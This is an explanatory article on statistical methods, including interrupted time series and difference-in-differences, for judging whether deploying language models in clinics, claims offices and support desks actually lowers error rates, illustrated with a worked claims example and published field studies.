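# Measuring whether deploying a language model changes error rates in real workflows

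## What it means for a deployment to change an error rate

Some clinics, support desks, claims offices and software teams report fewer mistakes since they began using large language models in their daily work. Whether the model caused the improvement is a question of causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates the effects of an action from changes that merely followed it. The object of study is a workflow, meaning the people, software and checks that turn incoming cases into finished work. An operational error is a mistake in that finished work, whoever or whatever made it. The recorded error rate is the number of errors the organisation finds and logs, divided by the number of cases it handles. In *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) searched the medical literature up to April 2025 and found only four peer-reviewed studies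 of language models in live clinical use. The studies used different denominators, time windows and units, and rarely measured safety.

Suppose an insurance claims office handles 10,000 claims a month. In month 12, its reviewers record 4.1% of the claims (410) as wrong. The office then introduces a language model that reads each file and drafts a decision for the claims handler. In month 18, the reviewers record 3.0% (300) as wrong. The recorded error rate has fallen by 1.1 percentage points, or just over a quarter. Measuring the effect of the deployment means working out how much of that fall the model caused.

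### The half that nobody can observe

Statisticians frame such questions with potential outcomes, an idea that *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces to Neyman's work on agricultural field trials in 1923 and to Rubin's in the 1970s. Every claim in month 18 has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the model in place, which is 1 if the office gets the claim wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Y(0) is the outcome for the same claim in the same month without the model. The effect on that claim is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the model prevents an error, +1 if it causes one and 0 if it makes no difference. The average effect over all the claims is the deployment effect, which equals the error rate with the model in place minus the rate the same workflow would have had without it, so a negative value means the model reduced errors.

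The office decides each claim only once, either with the deployment or without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a missing data problem in which at least one of the two outcomes is always missing. Here, the missing outcome is the counterfactual, what would have happened in month 18 without the deployment.

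A before-and-after comparison fills the blank with the figure from month 12. Write C for the error rate that month 18 would have had without the model, and suppose for now that the reviewers catch the same share of errors in both months. Then

3.0 − 4.1 = (3.0 − C) + (C − 4.1)

The term (3.0 − C) is the deployment effect, and (C − 4.1) is the change that would have happened anyway. The two recorded rates are compatible with different values of C. If C is 3.5, the model lowered the error rate by 0.5 points, and the other 0.6 points of the fall would have happened without it. If claims were getting harder and C is 4.4, the model lowered the rate by 1.4 points, more than the whole recorded fall. If C is 2.8, the model raised the rate by 0.2 points, even though the recorded rate fell.

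Setting C equal to 4.1 requires what Holland calls temporal stability, meaning that the outcome without the treatment does not depend on when it is measured. In his example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can usually assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. A claims office's error rate, however, could have changed over six months even without the deployment.

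Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on a single claim, by comparing units that get the treatment with units that do not. If chance alone decides which units get the treatment, the untreated group provides an estimate of C. Otherwise, the difference between the groups is only what Holland calls a prima facie effect, which may be due as much to which units are in each group as to the treatment.

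### Test accuracy and the error rate of finished work

If the model's vendor reports 97% accuracy on a test set of old claims, the office will not necessarily get 3% of its claims wrong. The test uses complete files, but in daily use a handler may paste in half a file or ask a narrow question, which changes the accuracy of the output. Handlers then accept, edit or ignore that output, and the error rate of the finished work depends on what they send out.

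In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured all three quantities in one randomised study. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to assess, either with one of three language models or by whatever means they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The final answers of participants who used a model contained one in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group, who used their usual means, did better. Part of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. The study is useful for the gaps between its three measurements,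 but the figures themselves do not carry over to trained staff with current systems, because the models date from 2024 and the participants were members of the public playing a part.

There is no standard adjustment for estimating the accuracy of people using a model from the model's accuracy alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians did not benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with ChatGPT-4o made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it, and they also outperformed the model alone.

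What happens in between becomes clearer in the counts that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Out of 736 decisions they got 215 wrong unaided, or 29.2%. With the advice they corrected 110 of those and spoiled 23 answers that had been right:

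215 − 110 + 23 = 128 wrong answers, or 17.4%

By the same counts, the model's own answers were wrong 92 times, or 12.5%. The physicians improved a good deal but still had a higher error rate than the model.

That result came from how the physicians handled disagreements with the model. They took its advice 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. Both rates shifted with the citations. When no citation seemed to support the model's answer, physicians accepted 34% of the correct advice and resisted 92% of the wrong advice; when at least one did, they accepted 76.9% and resisted only 34.8%. If the rates for unsupported answers applied to all the decisions and nothing else changed, the final error rate would be about 23%. With the rates for supported answers, it would be about 16%. The model's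 answers are identical in both calculations, and with a weaker model the order could reverse. The study had no control arm, so a second look at the question may explain some of the improvement, and exam-style questions are very different from live cases, but neither limitation affects the arithmetic.

The same dependence appears in live work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool built on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and raises a red alert over serious problems. Half the clinicians saw the alerts. For the rest, Penda ran the tool in shadow mode, logging its output without showing it. At the start, both groups left about as many visits with an unresolved red alert. Over that first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in relative terms among clinicians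 who saw the alerts, with an interval that included zero. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians who saw the alerts, against 40% in shadow mode, and the relative reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%. Penda had also tuned the alerts and sped up the software in the first month, so coaching was not the only change.

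### Access, use and intention-to-treat

A worker has access to a model when the organisation lets them work with it, and uses it when its output goes into a particular case. Workers with access may use the model in only a minority of their cases. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial from early 2024 in which the e-commerce company Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, chosen at random, an assistant that drafts replies. Agents with access used the drafts in 21.5% of chats, and 17.9% of these agents never used them. Agents with poorer customer ratings before the trial used them more.

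Comparing chats with AI text to chats without it would therefore mix the effect of the text with the difference between weaker and stronger agents. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing the randomly assigned groups, those given access and those not, whether or not people used the model. In that analysis, access at Alibaba cut the share of dissatisfied ratings by 1.2 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same issue within three days, the trial's closest measure of operational error. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where the outcomes easiest to attribute to a model tend to matter less than outcomes like mortality, which many other things also affect.

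People who never use the tool dilute an intention-to-treat estimate, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out. Dividing by the rate of use corrects for this. If access lowers the claims office's error rate by 0.3 points and handlers use the model on 30% of claims, the reduction is 0.3 / 0.30 = 1 point on the claims where they use it. The correction is valid only if access has no effect on the other claims. Ni and colleagues checked this among agents who had access but never used it, and found no significant change. At Penda, this assumption looks doubtful. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and held steady among those without it, so clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

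Studies also need a threshold for what counts as "use". *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, found that nearly everyone with a licence tried it within six months, but many did not use it regularly. It estimated a separate effect for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. An office deciding whether to buy licences mostly needs the intention-to-treat figure, because it can give people licences but can't ensure that they use them.

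### Why handlers count for more than claims

Suppose the claims office runs a one-month trial and randomly gives the model to 20 of its 40 handlers. Each handler processes 250 claims. The handlers with the model get 3.0% of claims wrong, and the others get 4.1% wrong. If the claims were independent, 5,000 in each group would give a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, well above zero.

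They are not independent. A careful handler is careful on all 250 claims, so part of the difference between the groups depends on which handlers the draw happened to pick. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of all the variation that lies between handlers, and with m claims per handler the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Even a ρ of 0.01, which here means that handlers' own error rates have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, gives a design effect of 1 + 249 × 0.01 = 3.49. The 10,000 claims then carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the interval runs from a rise of 0.3 points to a fall of 2.5. Doubling the number of handlers would raise the equivalent number of independent claims to about 5,700, while doubling the claims per handler would raise it only to about 3,300.

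Penda's study covered nearly 40,000 visits, but only 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. When Korom and colleagues adjusted for clustering by clinician and for differences among clinics and among patients, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors remained. The reduction in history-taking errors shrank from 31.8% to 25.3%. The reduction in investigation errors stayed at about 10% but was apparently no longer statistically significant.

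Randomising larger units leaves fewer of them and widens the interval, but there can be good reason to do it. Potential outcomes are well defined only if one worker's result does not depend on whether a colleague has the model. Handlers who share a room also share tips and template letters, so the comparison group gets some of the model's benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises matching the unit of randomisation to how such influence spreads, which may mean randomising whole teams or sites.

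### Other explanations for the fall

The office in the original example ran no trial. It gave the model to everybody at once, so it counts as a single unit however many claims it handles, and its month-18 figure can be compared only with its own earlier figures. Several things other than the model could have lowered the rate. Errors may already have been falling before the model arrived. The office may have changed something else in the same months, such as a form or a training course. It may have narrowed its definition of an error, or more lenient reviewers may have taken over. The mix of claims may also have shifted towards easy ones.

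## Interrupted time series: comparing a workflow with its own past

Suppose the claims office's monthly figures for the year before deployment show the recorded error rate falling by 0.1 percentage points a month, from 5.2% in month 1 to 4.1% in month 12. If that trend had continued without the model, the rate would have been 3.5% in month 18. The office recorded 3.0% that month, so the estimated effect of deployment is −0.5 points, rather than the −1.1 points found by comparing month 18 with month 12.

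An interrupted time series projects a workflow's earlier trend forward and compares the projection with what happened after deployment. Epidemiologists use it for laws and health programmes that reach a whole population at once. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when a randomised trial isn't possible.

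### Segmented regression

Analysts usually estimate the trend and the effect together with a segmented regression, which fits one line to the months before deployment and another to the months after:

Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T)·D_t + e_t

Y_t is the error rate in month t. T is the first month with the model, which is month 13 for the claims office. D_t is 0 before month T and 1 from then on. The other terms are:

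- b0, the starting level, which is the height of the line at month 0 (5.3%)
- b1, the earlier trend, which is the change per month before deployment (−0.1 points)
- b2, the jump at deployment, which is the gap in month T between the new line and the old one carried forward
- b3, the change of slope, which is the monthly trend after deployment minus the monthly trend before it
- e_t, the remainder, which is whatever moves a single month off the line

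The counterfactual for any later month is b0 + b1·t, so the estimated effect in that month is b2 + b3·(t − T). An effect of −0.5 points in month 18, five months after T = 13, could come from an immediate drop of 0.5 points with no change in slope, or from no immediate drop and a slope that is lower by 0.1 points a month. By month 24, the effect would still be −0.5 points with the immediate drop, but −1.1 points with the lower slope.

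The standard tutorial on the method is *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016). Its original equation multiplied D_t by t instead of by (t − T), and Lopez Bernal and colleagues published a correction in 2020. The fitted lines are the same either way, but the meaning of b2 changes. If the model only steepened the claims office's slope, the uncorrected equation would give b2 = +1.3, which is the gap between the two lines at month 0, a year before the model arrived. A reader could mistake this for a sudden rise in errors.

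The tutorial also advises analysts to decide before looking at the data whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or both, and whether the effect should come after a delay. Software that stops a handler from submitting an incomplete claim should produce a jump, while a drafting tool that people take months to learn is more likely to change the slope. An analyst who picks the shape after seeing the results is more likely to mistake chance variation for an effect.

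### How much history the projection needs

With 10,000 claims a month and an error rate of about 4.6%, the monthly rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. A line fitted to 12 such months and extended six months past its end has a standard error of about the same size. The 95% confidence interval for the effect in month 18 therefore runs from a fall of about 1.0 point to a rise of 0.03 points. Another year of earlier data, if it followed the same trend, would narrow the interval to a fall of 0.1 to 0.9 points.

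Committing in advance to a pure jump, with no change in slope, also makes the estimate more precise, because all six months of data since deployment then go into estimating the size of the jump. An estimated drop of 0.5 points would have an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The extra precision depends entirely on the assumption that the slope stayed the same.

There is no fixed minimum number of months. Longer histories generally give more power, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against including old data if the trend has changed substantially since. The office should assign each error to the month when it occurred. If errors surface through appeals, the latest months will look best because customers have had less time to complain. The office should therefore count only errors found within, say, 60 days of each decision. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of AI-assisted feedback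 to programmers at one software company, uses the dates of the code changes to sort defects into before and after periods.

The intervals above also assume that one month's deviation from the line has no bearing on the next. In practice, a careless temporary worker may stay for three months and a backlog may take a whole season to clear. Statisticians call this resemblance between neighbouring periods autocorrelation. If the correlation between one month and the next is r and fades steadily over longer gaps, the variance of an average over a long series grows by a factor of about

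(1 + r) / (1 − r)

If the correlation between adjacent months (r) is 0.4, the variance is 2.33 times what an ordinary regression assumes. Twelve months then carry about as much information as five independent ones, and the correct interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the one from the ordinary regression. Ignoring this correlation is the same mistake as treating 250 claims by one handler as independent. Analysts check the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted line) for autocorrelation and, if they find it, use a method that accounts for it, such as Prais regression or an ARIMA model. However, 18 months of data are too few to estimate r well.

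Seasons cause some autocorrelation, and they can also bias the estimate. If month 1 is January, the claims office's data with the model cover only January to June. A winter rise in difficult storm claims would affect a larger share of those months than of the year before. Analysts can add a term for each calendar month or a smooth yearly curve, but a single year of earlier data contains each month only once, too little to separate the season from the trend.

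Error counts also need a different kind of regression, usually a Poisson model, which predicts the number of errors and includes the number of claims as an offset, so that a busy month with more errors does not look like a worse one. The model works on a logarithmic scale, so it expresses effects as ratios and projects a constant percentage decline rather than a straight line. A straight line through the office's figures would reach zero errors in month 53, which is implausible. A constant percentage decline from 5.2% to 4.1% over the same 11 months leads to 3.6% in month 18 instead of 3.5%, and the estimated effect becomes −0.6 points. Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson model assumes, so analysts widen the intervals.

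Lopez Bernal and colleagues demonstrate these adjustments on 59 months of Italian hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with a smoking ban in January 2005 as the interruption. The basic model estimated an 11% fall in admissions, with an interval of 7.5% to 13.6%. After they adjusted for season and for the extra variation, the estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to between 4.7% and 16.1%. That series had 600 to 1,100 events every month. A support desk that logs 20 serious errors a month has much less data to support such adjustments.

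### Phase-in periods and repeated updates

Few deployments start on a single day. Penda Health, for example, was still adjusting its tool in the first month. Analysts can exclude this phase-in period or give it a separate term in the model, but they should fix its length before they see the results. Otherwise they can move the start date until the effect looks most favorable.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses the day the platform began testing its writing tool as the intervention date, rather than the full launch about six months later. This gave a clean break in the series. The researchers did not know how the feature had differed during testing, so they could not have interpreted a second break at the launch.

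The start date should come from the rollout plan, not the outcome data. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) describes simulated data in which adopting a language model has no effect on researchers' output, yet output spikes in the month of adoption and then drops straight back. Something similar could happen in the claims office if it dated each handler's start from the first claim they completed with the model. Handlers are more likely to first use the model in a busy month, and busy months may have unusual error rates.

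After launch, vendors replace the underlying model and staff rewrite the prompts. An analyst can add each dated update to the regression as another interruption, with its own jump and change in slope. These coefficients measure departures from the line since the previous update, not from the trend before the first deployment. Each stretch between updates also needs enough data to fit its own line. If updates arrive every six weeks, monthly figures give only one or two points per stretch. The office can then switch to weekly figures, or estimate one effect for the tool as its vendor maintains it, without judging individual versions.

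*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compares the two batches of interviews before and after each of three updates to an AI agent that conducts interviews. After the 12 April update, an overall quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. The index did not change after the 16 July update and rose by 0.12 after the 29 July update, with no detectable change in critical failures. The log of changes does not fully explain the timing of the shifts. The April update may have taken several batches to show its full effect, someone may have changed the live system without logging it, or the mix of interviewees may have shifted.

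### Other changes at the same date

Suppose the claims office also introduced a new claim form in month 13. A variable for the form would be 0 up to month 12 and 1 afterwards, the same as D_t, so no regression on this series can separate the form's effect from the model's. Training and extra staff often come with a deployment and cause the same problem. An office that would always train its staff when it installs the model may only need the combined effect, but it can't attribute that effect to the model alone.

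The timing of a deployment can also make a tool look more effective than it is. Managers tend to buy a tool after a period of high error rates, and a rate that is high partly by chance usually falls afterwards, even if the tool has no effect.

An event is easier to account for if it happens at a different time from the deployment. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, which studies a hospital's prediction system and not a language model, found that the average cost per patient was already falling by €129 a quarter before the system was introduced. The analysis treated the start of the COVID-19 period as a separate interruption, when costs jumped by €5,128. Otherwise, the pandemic would have distorted the estimate of the AI system's effect.

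When something else changes in the same month as the deployment, the most useful addition is a control series from a comparable workflow that did not get the model. Suppose a second claims office adopts the same form in month 13 but not the model. Its trend pointed to an error rate of 3.8% in month 18, and it records 3.6%, which is 0.2 points lower. The first office's rate was 0.5 points below its trend. Subtracting the second office's 0.2 points gives an estimate of −0.3 points for the model. The other 0.2 points reflect the form or something else that both offices shared.

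Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, simulated several ways of adding a control series, with data sets of 24 to 312 time points. Subtracting one series from the other and analysing the difference as a single interrupted time series was among the most robust methods. It did best overall when the regression also included a flexible curve over time. Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the language model. A controlled interrupted time series allows the groups to have different trends beforehand, as long as the gap between them would have kept following its earlier trend. Manca and colleagues also found that tests on pre-intervention data often miss violations of the trend assumption, so passing such a test is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

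An office with no sister office can use a negative control outcome, a measure that the model should not affect but that other suspected causes would. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* gives the example of studying suicide as an outcome of smoking. If smokers appear to have a higher suicide rate, the cause is probably some other difference between smokers and non-smokers. The claims office could track mistakes in customer addresses, which handlers type by hand without the model. If those mistakes also fell in month 13, extra staff or more careful work would be a likely explanation. If they did not, the office could rule out only causes that would have reduced address mistakes, which excludes changes such as a new form that clarifies the medical questions.

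Analysts can also rerun the regression with placebo dates, on which nothing happened. The claims office could pretend that the model arrived in month 7 and look for a break, using only months 1 to 12 because later months would include the real change. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) applied placebo dates to the style of research papers, with November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the real interruption. The largest change came at the real date in 19 of 20 comparisons, but earlier dates often gave changes in the same direction. For em dashes in AI papers, the estimate was 0.47 at the 2018 placebo date, 1.18 at the 2021 date and 2.35 at the real one. The style was already drifting, so analysts should not attribute all of the 2.35 to language models. Placebo dates reveal this kind of curved trend, but not the effect of a new form introduced in the same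 month as the model.

The office could also switch the model off for a while, on dates set in advance. If errors climb back to the old trend and fall again when the model returns, any other explanation has to account for both changes, which a permanent change such as a new form would not. The result is harder to interpret if people's skills have changed in the meantime. Errors might stay low after a withdrawal because people have learned from the tool, as clinicians at Penda seem to have done, even though the tool caused the improvement. Handlers who are out of practice could do worse than they did before the deployment, which would exaggerate the tool's effect.

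### Studies of deployed language models

Published before-and-after studies often have no error rate from before the deployment. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) timed therapists at a hospital in Kyoto as they wrote 16 summaries without an AI drafting tool and 22 with it. The median time fell from 23 minutes to 10. Nakano and Imura also found at least one error in each of nine of the 11 AI drafts they checked. But therapists correct the drafts before finishing them, and nobody counted the errors in finished summaries from either period. The study is good evidence that the therapists needed less time, but it provides none about whether operational errors rose or fell.

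At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians type each prescriber's directions into a standard form, and a pharmacist checks the result. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early deployment there of MEDIC, a tool that uses a small language model to pick out details such as the dose and frequency. MEDIC then suggests a standard wording and warns technicians when what they type does not match the prescription. The main outcome was the rate of near misses, meaning the share of directions that pharmacists sent back for correction. This rate fell by 33% (95% interval 26% to 40%) after MEDIC replaced the previous system.

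That previous system was also automated, combining rules with machine learning, so the 33% is the difference between two automated tools, not the effect of introducing automation. Pais and colleagues don't report the underlying rates or the dates of the two periods, and they don't model any earlier trend. If near misses had already been falling by 3% a month and the middles of the two periods were six months apart, the trend alone would have produced a fall of 17%. The narrow interval doesn't account for such a trend, because it covers only chance variation. The team also kept updating MEDIC during the test, using suggestions that technicians had rejected and errors that pharmacists had caught, so the estimate averages over several versions. A near miss is an error that a pharmacist noticed, so if the tidier wording led pharmacists to check less closely, near misses would fall while more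 errors reached patients. The result suggests that MEDIC was better than the old system, but 33% is not a reliable estimate of how much better.

Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Medical Record Quality Control System (MRQCS)*, analysed a much longer series: 84 months of checks on 43,324 patient records at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing. The hospital's software checks for missing, late or contradictory entries. It relies mostly on fixed rules, and doctors can also ask a language model to review a document, so the results are weak evidence of the language model's own effect. The regression has three interruptions: the software's launch, a later switch to running its checks before human review, and a block introduced in May 2025 that stopped doctors from completing a record with certain defects.

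Zhu and colleagues ran several of the checks described above. They found no substantial autocorrelation, and a placebo date in January 2020 showed no effect. When they moved the second interruption by up to two months, the estimated jump kept its direction, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.52 on the model's logarithmic scale. These checks could not establish what the recorded rate was measuring. The share of checked records with a defect rose from 20.4% in 2019 to 60.0% in 2025, and they attribute most of the rise to better detection. The hospital had also begun adding records with poor software scores to its random sample, and the reviewers changed over the years.

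The block in May 2025 offers a cleaner test because it acts directly on the doctors' work. The odds of a recorded defect immediately fell by about 36%, but the slope also turned upwards, by enough to cancel the drop within about five months. By December 2025 the fitted rate was above the level that the previous trend predicted, which an analysis that reported only the initial drop would have missed.

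Zhu and colleagues also report a "genuine reduction" in high-risk defects, with the rate in December 2025 about 48 percentage points below the counterfactual projection. The share of records with such a defect never exceeded 10% in any year, so a gap that large must come from the projection. High-risk defects were rising from about 1% in the 23 months before the first interruption. If that trend had continued for another five years, more than half of all checked records would have contained one. The study had no comparison hospital to check that projection against.

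## Difference-in-differences: comparing a workflow with one that did not get the model

Difference-in-differences replaces the projected trend with data from a similar workflow that did not get the model. It subtracts the change in that workflow's error rate from the change in the error rate of the workflow that got the model.

Between months 12 and 18, the claims office went from 4.1% to 3.0%, and its sister office, which got the new form but not the model, went from 4.3% to 3.6%. The estimated effect of the deployment is

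(3.0 − 4.1) − (3.6 − 4.3) = −1.1 − (−0.7) = −0.4 percentage points

### The parallel-trends assumption

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a survey of the method, set out what has to be true for this subtraction to give the right answer. Write Y_before(0) and Y_after(0) for the outcomes without the model in the two periods, and E for the average over a group. The parallel-trends assumption is

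E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | model group] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | comparison group]

The sister office's error rate fell by 0.7 points. We can't observe how the rate in the office that got the model would have changed without it. If it would also have fallen by 0.7 points, it would have gone from 4.1% to 4.1 − 0.7 = 3.4%. The actual rate was 3.0%, so the model's estimated effect is 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4 points.

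Difference-in-differences does not require the two offices to have the same error rate. One may always get harder claims, provided that this adds the same number of percentage points to its error rate in both periods. The method fails if something changes between the two periods and affects the offices differently, such as a storm that floods only one of their regions.

The method also requires that the deployment have no effect before it starts. If handlers had set difficult claims aside in month 12 to wait for the model, the office's starting error rate would have been artificially low, and the model would look less effective than it is. Finally, the sister office's errors must not depend on whether the claims office has the model. If all these conditions hold, the result is the average effect on the group that got the model. The sister office might see a different effect if it deployed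 the same model.

The controlled interrupted time series gave an estimate of −0.3 points for the same two offices. Before the deployment, the claims office's rate had been falling by 0.6 points every six months and the sister office's by 0.5. Only the controlled time series projects that difference in trends past the deployment.

Analysts usually obtain the estimate from a two-way fixed effects regression, which has one intercept per unit and one per period:

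Y_it = a_i + c_t + β·D_it + e_it

D_it is 1 for the group with the model after deployment and 0 otherwise. With two groups and two periods, β is exactly the −0.4 calculated by hand. If groups adopt the model at different dates, β can be misleading.

With 10,000 claims behind each of the four rates, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.3 if the claims were independent. This interval is too narrow because it leaves out events that affect a whole office, such as the departure of a good manager. Roth and colleagues explain that the usual standard errors account for such events only if both groups contain many independent units. Four rates from two offices do not show how far the offices normally drift apart in six months.

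### Percentage points or ratios

Suppose the sister office had instead gone from 8% to 6%. In percentage points, the estimate is

−1.1 − (−2.0) = +0.9

and the model looks harmful. But the sister office's rate fell by a quarter and the claims office's by slightly more than a quarter, so the ratio of ratios is

(3.0 / 4.1) / (6.0 / 8.0) = 0.98

which is almost no effect. The two calculations use the same four rates but different counterfactuals. The one in points assumes that the claims office would have lost 2 points and reached 2.1%. The one in ratios assumes that it would have lost a quarter of its errors and reached 3.1%.

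Both assumptions can hold together only if the offices started with the same error rate or neither rate would have changed without the model. If the rates start at p and q and would both have fallen by d points, the proportional falls are d/p and d/q, which are equal only if p = q or d = 0. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved a more general result in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* They showed that parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes essentially only if treatment was as good as random, outcomes would have been stable without treatment, or the population is a mixture of one group that meets the first condition and another that meets the second.

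They also show that for yes/no outcomes, parallel trends does not depend on how analysts code the two answers. This doesn't settle whether to use points or ratios, because recoding right and wrong claims only rescales the difference between averages, whereas a ratio divides one average by another.

The choice between percentage points and ratios matters most for rare errors, because subtracting a change in points from a small rate can give a negative number. Suppose the claims office paid the wrong person in 0.4% of cases before it got the model, and the sister office's rate for the same mistake then fell from 2.0% to 1.5%. Parallel trends in points implies that the claims office's rate without the model would have been −0.1%, which is impossible, while parallel trends in ratios implies 0.3%. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied the parallel trends assumption to the whole distribution of wages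 in US minimum-wage data from 2007 to 2015, it similarly implied a negative share of people earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour.

The office should choose the scale according to what else changes error rates in both places. Ratios suit a proportional effect, such as a clearer form that prevents a quarter of all mistakes, while points suit a fixed addition, such as a faulty data feed that spoils one claim in 200 at each office. Differences in checking also favour ratios. If one office's reviewers catch 80% of errors and the other's catch 40%, the same real improvement looks twice as large in points at the first office, but the ratio is the same at both.

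Earlier data can help the analyst choose between the gap in the offices' error rates and the ratio of those rates, since one may have been steadier. The analyst should record the choice before seeing any results from after the deployment. Otherwise, an organisation with the figures above could choose whether to report that its tool is harmful or that it makes no difference.

For ratios, the usual tool is again a Poisson regression. The online guide *Concerns in DID* gives the effect as exp(β) − 1, which is −2% when the ratio of ratios is 0.98. The regression can also include months with no errors, where the logarithm of the rate is undefined. The choice between differences and ratios matters less when the comparison office has a similar starting rate. With the original sister office, which started at 4.3%, the ratio method gives a counterfactual of 3.43% and, after rounding, the same effect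 of −0.4 points.

### What earlier trends can show

Analysts commonly support the parallel-trends assumption by checking whether the two groups' error rates moved together before the deployment. If the rates had been drifting apart for a year, analysts would have little reason to expect them to move in parallel afterwards. A long history of moving together is more reassuring than a short one because, as a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog points out, more periods give a difference in trends more time to emerge.

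Even if two groups' error rates moved in parallel before deployment, they might not have stayed parallel without the model. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang: boys and girls grow at similar rates until about age 13, when their average heights diverge. Jewish boys have their bar mitzvah at 13, so comparing their growth with girls' could wrongly suggest that the ceremony makes boys taller. Similarly, error rates at two claims offices could move in parallel for years until one office loses its most experienced staff in the month the model arrives.

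The usual statistical test assumes that the earlier trends were the same and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence, so with too little data it can miss even a large difference. With twelve months of claims from both offices, the estimated difference in trends would have a standard error of about 0.15 points per six months, if the claims were independent. The test would therefore miss a true difference of 0.3 points half the time, although a difference that large could account for three quarters of the estimated effect. It would detect the actual difference of 0.1 points about one time in ten.

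In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) took 12 papers from three leading economics journals and simulated steady differences in trend that the usual test for differences in pre-treatment trends would detect half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Larger samples don't always solve the problem. In simulations with a sample size of 1,000, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that the test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period, which adds up to 0.2 after four periods, in only 63% of runs.

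Proceeding only when the test finds nothing can make the bias worse. Suppose the claims office was already improving faster than its sister office. The test is more likely to miss this if the claims office's error rate happened to be high in month 12, because that hides the earlier improvement. But the effect is measured from month 12, so the high rate also exaggerates the fall to month 18. In most of the cases Roth simulated, the bias was larger among the data sets that passed the test than among all the data sets.

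An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by treating the difference in trends as large until the data show that it is small. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) develops several such tests and applies them to data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, where the tests cast doubt on effects that undetected trend differences could explain. For the claims offices, the estimated difference is 0.1 points per six months, and the data can rule out only differences above about 0.35. A difference of 0.35 would be nearly as large as the effect, so the earlier data provide little support for the effect.

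### How large a violation would overturn the result

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no test with a range of possible violations. Let δ be the amount by which the two groups' trends would have differed after the deployment, had there been no model. Parallel trends sets δ to zero. Their relative-magnitudes bound instead assumes that

|δ| ≤ M × (the largest difference in trends between consecutive periods before deployment)

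If each six months counts as one period, the only earlier difference in trends is 0.1 points, so with M = 1 the effect lies between −0.5 and −0.3 points. The range reaches zero at M = 4, which means the trends would have had to differ by four times as much as before for the whole estimate to be an artefact.

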